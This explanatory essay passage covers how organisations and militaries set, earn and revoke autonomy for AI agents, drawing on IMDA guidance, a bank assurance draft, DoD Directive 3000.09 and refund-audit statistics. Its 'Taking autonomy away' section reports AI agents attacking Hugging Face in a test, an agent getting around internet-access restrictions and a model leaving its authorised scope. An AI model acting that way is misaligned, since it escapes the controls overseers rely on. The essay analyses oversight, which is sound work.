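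IMDA also recommends asking for approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It would also let users add their own triggers, such as any purchase above a set amount. If the approval system fails or nobody is available, the agent should treat the action as refused. This default is sensible for a refund, but not for a half-finished repair to a live database.

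### A bank's approvals under test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* grades actions mainly by reversibility, from reading data to creating other agents. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and releasing a payment is irreversible. On this scale alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that prepares bank transfers for one-click approval. Access to sensitive data can change that ranking, so the draft records that access separately.

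The draft grades autonomy by what the agent does and who or what takes over when it can't continue. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. In T4, nobody approves actions in real time, but software blocks anything outside the agent's limits and the system falls back to a tested safe state.

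If a bank claims T2 but its reviewers approve by reflex, the draft reclassifies the system as T3. The bank must then show how well people take over when the agent asks, including how soon they respond and how long they need to regain control.

A higher tier isn't always more dangerous. A T4 system that stops safely may be a better choice than a T3 system that relies on someone who has stopped paying attention. The draft gives card-fraud software as an example of T4, because it approves or declines payments in milliseconds but only within preset rules.

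The draft also distinguishes between a bank's description of an agent, the bank's own tests and tests by an independent assessor. An agent's overall level of assurance is the lowest of its levels for autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls. If human approval is untested, independent tests of the agent's permissions don't raise the overall level.

This is still a proposal. Its research questions include whether different reviewers would put the same agent in the same tier, and whether people's responses to planted errors predict how they respond to unusual cases in real work. The proposal acknowledges that banks and vendors have reasons to classify their agents favourably. Its main remedy is to disregard claims made without evidence, which helps only if a regulator or customer insists on seeing the evidence.

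### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

The US military has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions. The word "appropriate" allows the amount of supervision to vary with the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said that the directive sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

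The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them and decide when to fire. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

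"Semi-autonomous" is therefore a narrower term here than in civilian use. Under the weapons definition, an assistant that pays small refunds while a clerk watches would count as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. Calling an operator-supervised weapon semi-autonomous could hide the fact that nobody chose the target.

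The directive normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against equipment such as incoming missiles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgement.

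The exemption for defensive systems makes sense where an attack leaves no time to approve each shot. But the shootdown of the British Tornado in Kuwait shows that these systems can also kill friendly crews, so the lack of time doesn't justify examining them less carefully before use.

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, one of its aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, with the deadline falling in early September.

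Other documents can move the limit too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new version of the military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026. The doctrine says that people currently initiate actions, but it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, so this doesn't contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future.

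Congress could set the limits of autonomy by law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Unlike a directive, a law would bind the Pentagon until Congress changed it.

### Earning more autonomy

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under their principle of human oversight, wider autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". They recommend that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, and that deploying organisations match supervision to the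 risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. For common errors, an organisation can gather enough fairly easily. If the retailer audits 300 small refunds a month, after six months it will have checked 1,800 and can estimate a 2% error rate to within about two-thirds of a percentage point.

Severe failures are much harder to assess because they are rare. Suppose the assistant pays 10,000 small refunds a month for six months without a serious failure, such as a fraud ring that exploits it for $50,000. Those 60,000 clean refunds are still compatible with a failure rate of one in 20,000, or one every two months. At that rate, severe failures would cost an average of $25,000 a month, more than four times the loss from ordinary errors.

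The record may also come from easier conditions than the ones the agent will face next. If a clerk approved every refund, the record reflects both the clerk's work and the assistant's, so it can't show what the assistant would do alone. Similarly, 60,000 refunds below $100 don't reveal much about how the assistant would handle $2,000 claims, which attract more determined thieves.

Software updates are a further problem because, under the finance draft, a change to the model that could alter tested behaviour normally voids the profile. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the retailer can never collect more than 30,000 clean refunds on one version. Discarding all earlier evidence would be excessive if the new model is similar, but it would be careless to treat that evidence as proof that the new model is reliable.

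An organisation can learn more from blocked attempts and simulated attacks than from counting days without a disaster. If the assistant tries to change bank details ten times in a month and the permission check stops it each time, the retailer learns, without any loss, that it depends on that check. The retailer can also submit invented fraudulent claims to its own system, which tests dangerous cases without waiting for real fraud.

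When the evidence supports more autonomy, the retailer can raise the limit in steps. It might let the assistant pay refunds of up to $150 for a random half of customers while clerks continue to handle refunds for the other half. If auditors check both groups equally carefully, the retailer can directly compare losses and wrong refusals between the groups. Random assignment avoids the problem in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode, where users chose their own mode.

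### Taking autonomy away

Reducing autonomy should be easier than increasing it. If the retailer tightens a limit unnecessarily, customers wait longer and clerks do some extra work, but if it leaves a limit too loose, it may lose money it can't recover. The owner should therefore be able to tighten a limit at once on weak evidence, but should need strong evidence to loosen it.

Some events should tighten the limit without waiting for the owner. These could include 13 errors in the monthly sample, a new model, a new tool, broader credentials, or a fall in the clerks' detection rate. In an example from the finance draft, the vendor of a bank's payment agent releases a new model version. This change is on the list of events that affect the profile, so the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. Its governance committee sees this the same day.

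An organisation can tighten an agent's limits without switching it off. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first slows an agent's use of its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. An organisation that can only shut the agent down may hesitate when signs of trouble are unclear, because it would lose work.

OpenAI tightened its limits several times in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a July test. In September, according to Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. It also brought back a long-running model under added monitoring. Reuters, citing The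 Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a condition that average performance can't outweigh. A model that takes actions nobody authorised can be unfit for release even if it completes more tasks than its predecessor. The pauses also show that a company may need limits during training and testing, before the model has any customers. But OpenAI set these limits and stood to gain from loosening them, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to check the evidence before such a model returns.

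### Who decides in practice

Even when a company gives a risk committee the power to set limits, the vendor has often already set them through its defaults. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, many users got an automatic reviewer without having chosen one. IMDA warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has permissive default settings, and advises organisations to tighten them before use.

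Defaults also determine how long an approval lasts. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, it can read files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. An engineer's approval in January may therefore still authorise the command in June, when the project holds real customer data. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later version of the command looks suspicious, but this depends on the software detecting the danger.

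Administrators can override such defaults for a whole organisation. They may need to, because a central committee can't examine every agent once staff create their own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* cites a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. The draft proposes a limit on the platform itself that no agent built there could exceed. This would avoid much repeated checking, but a fault in the limit could affect every agent at once.

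Users can undo much of this work if they can switch off approval prompts, as they did from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. Doing so saves the user time on every task, but her employer or its customers may bear any resulting loss. An administrator can remove the option for projects that involve live systems or secrets and leave it available for prototypes. IMDA likewise recommends enforcing approval through the system where possible, not only through the agent's instructions.

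Regulators currently leave many decisions about autonomy to organisations. In April 2026, according to the finance draft, US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk management guidance and directed banks to their broader risk-management practices instead. The EU's duties on human oversight of high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, and IMDA offers guidance and examples. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governance lags behind how organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

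Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. A buyer could then compare agents without relying on vendors' claims. But the buyer's settings can change how much the agent does alone, so a certificate for the product wouldn't show how safely a particular company uses it.

### When competitors move first

Competition encourages organisations to loosen limits before they have enough evidence. Suppose 20 retailers each remove a safeguard, and each then has a 5% chance of a ruinous fraud within a year. On average, 19 will finish the year with lower costs and a clean record. A competitor that keeps the safeguard will have higher costs and no visible benefit, and its managers may conclude that the safeguard is a waste of money.

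This pressure is more serious in the military, because people can die when a faster opponent wins. NDTV reports that the new targeting doctrine says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Gallego, who worries instead that the Pentagon will move too fast to consider the consequences. He also argues that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

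Neither argument is enough to decide how much autonomy a particular weapon should have. The case for speed is most convincing for intercepting a missile, where waiting for a person could mean losing the base. It is much weaker for choosing a building to bomb from a list prepared days earlier. A department that cites the speed of war should have to show, for each use, how long the decision can wait.

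Pressure to move faster isn't always harmful, because caution can hurt people too. Waymo's reduced use of remote confirmation may prevent another night of blocked ambulances, and customers benefit when a retailer pays small refunds in seconds. But the worst failures may not appear for years, which makes them hard to weigh against benefits that appear every day.

Sharing incident data would partly correct this. If the 20 retailers each handled 10,000 small refunds a month and pooled six months of results, they would have data on 1.2 million refunds. If none of those refunds involved a serious failure, the retailers could be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below one in 400,000, or about one failure per retailer every 40 months. That limit is 20 times lower than any of them could establish alone in the same period. However, it would apply only if the retailers used similar systems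 under similar conditions, and if they all relied on the same model, one newly discovered trick could work against all of them on the same day.
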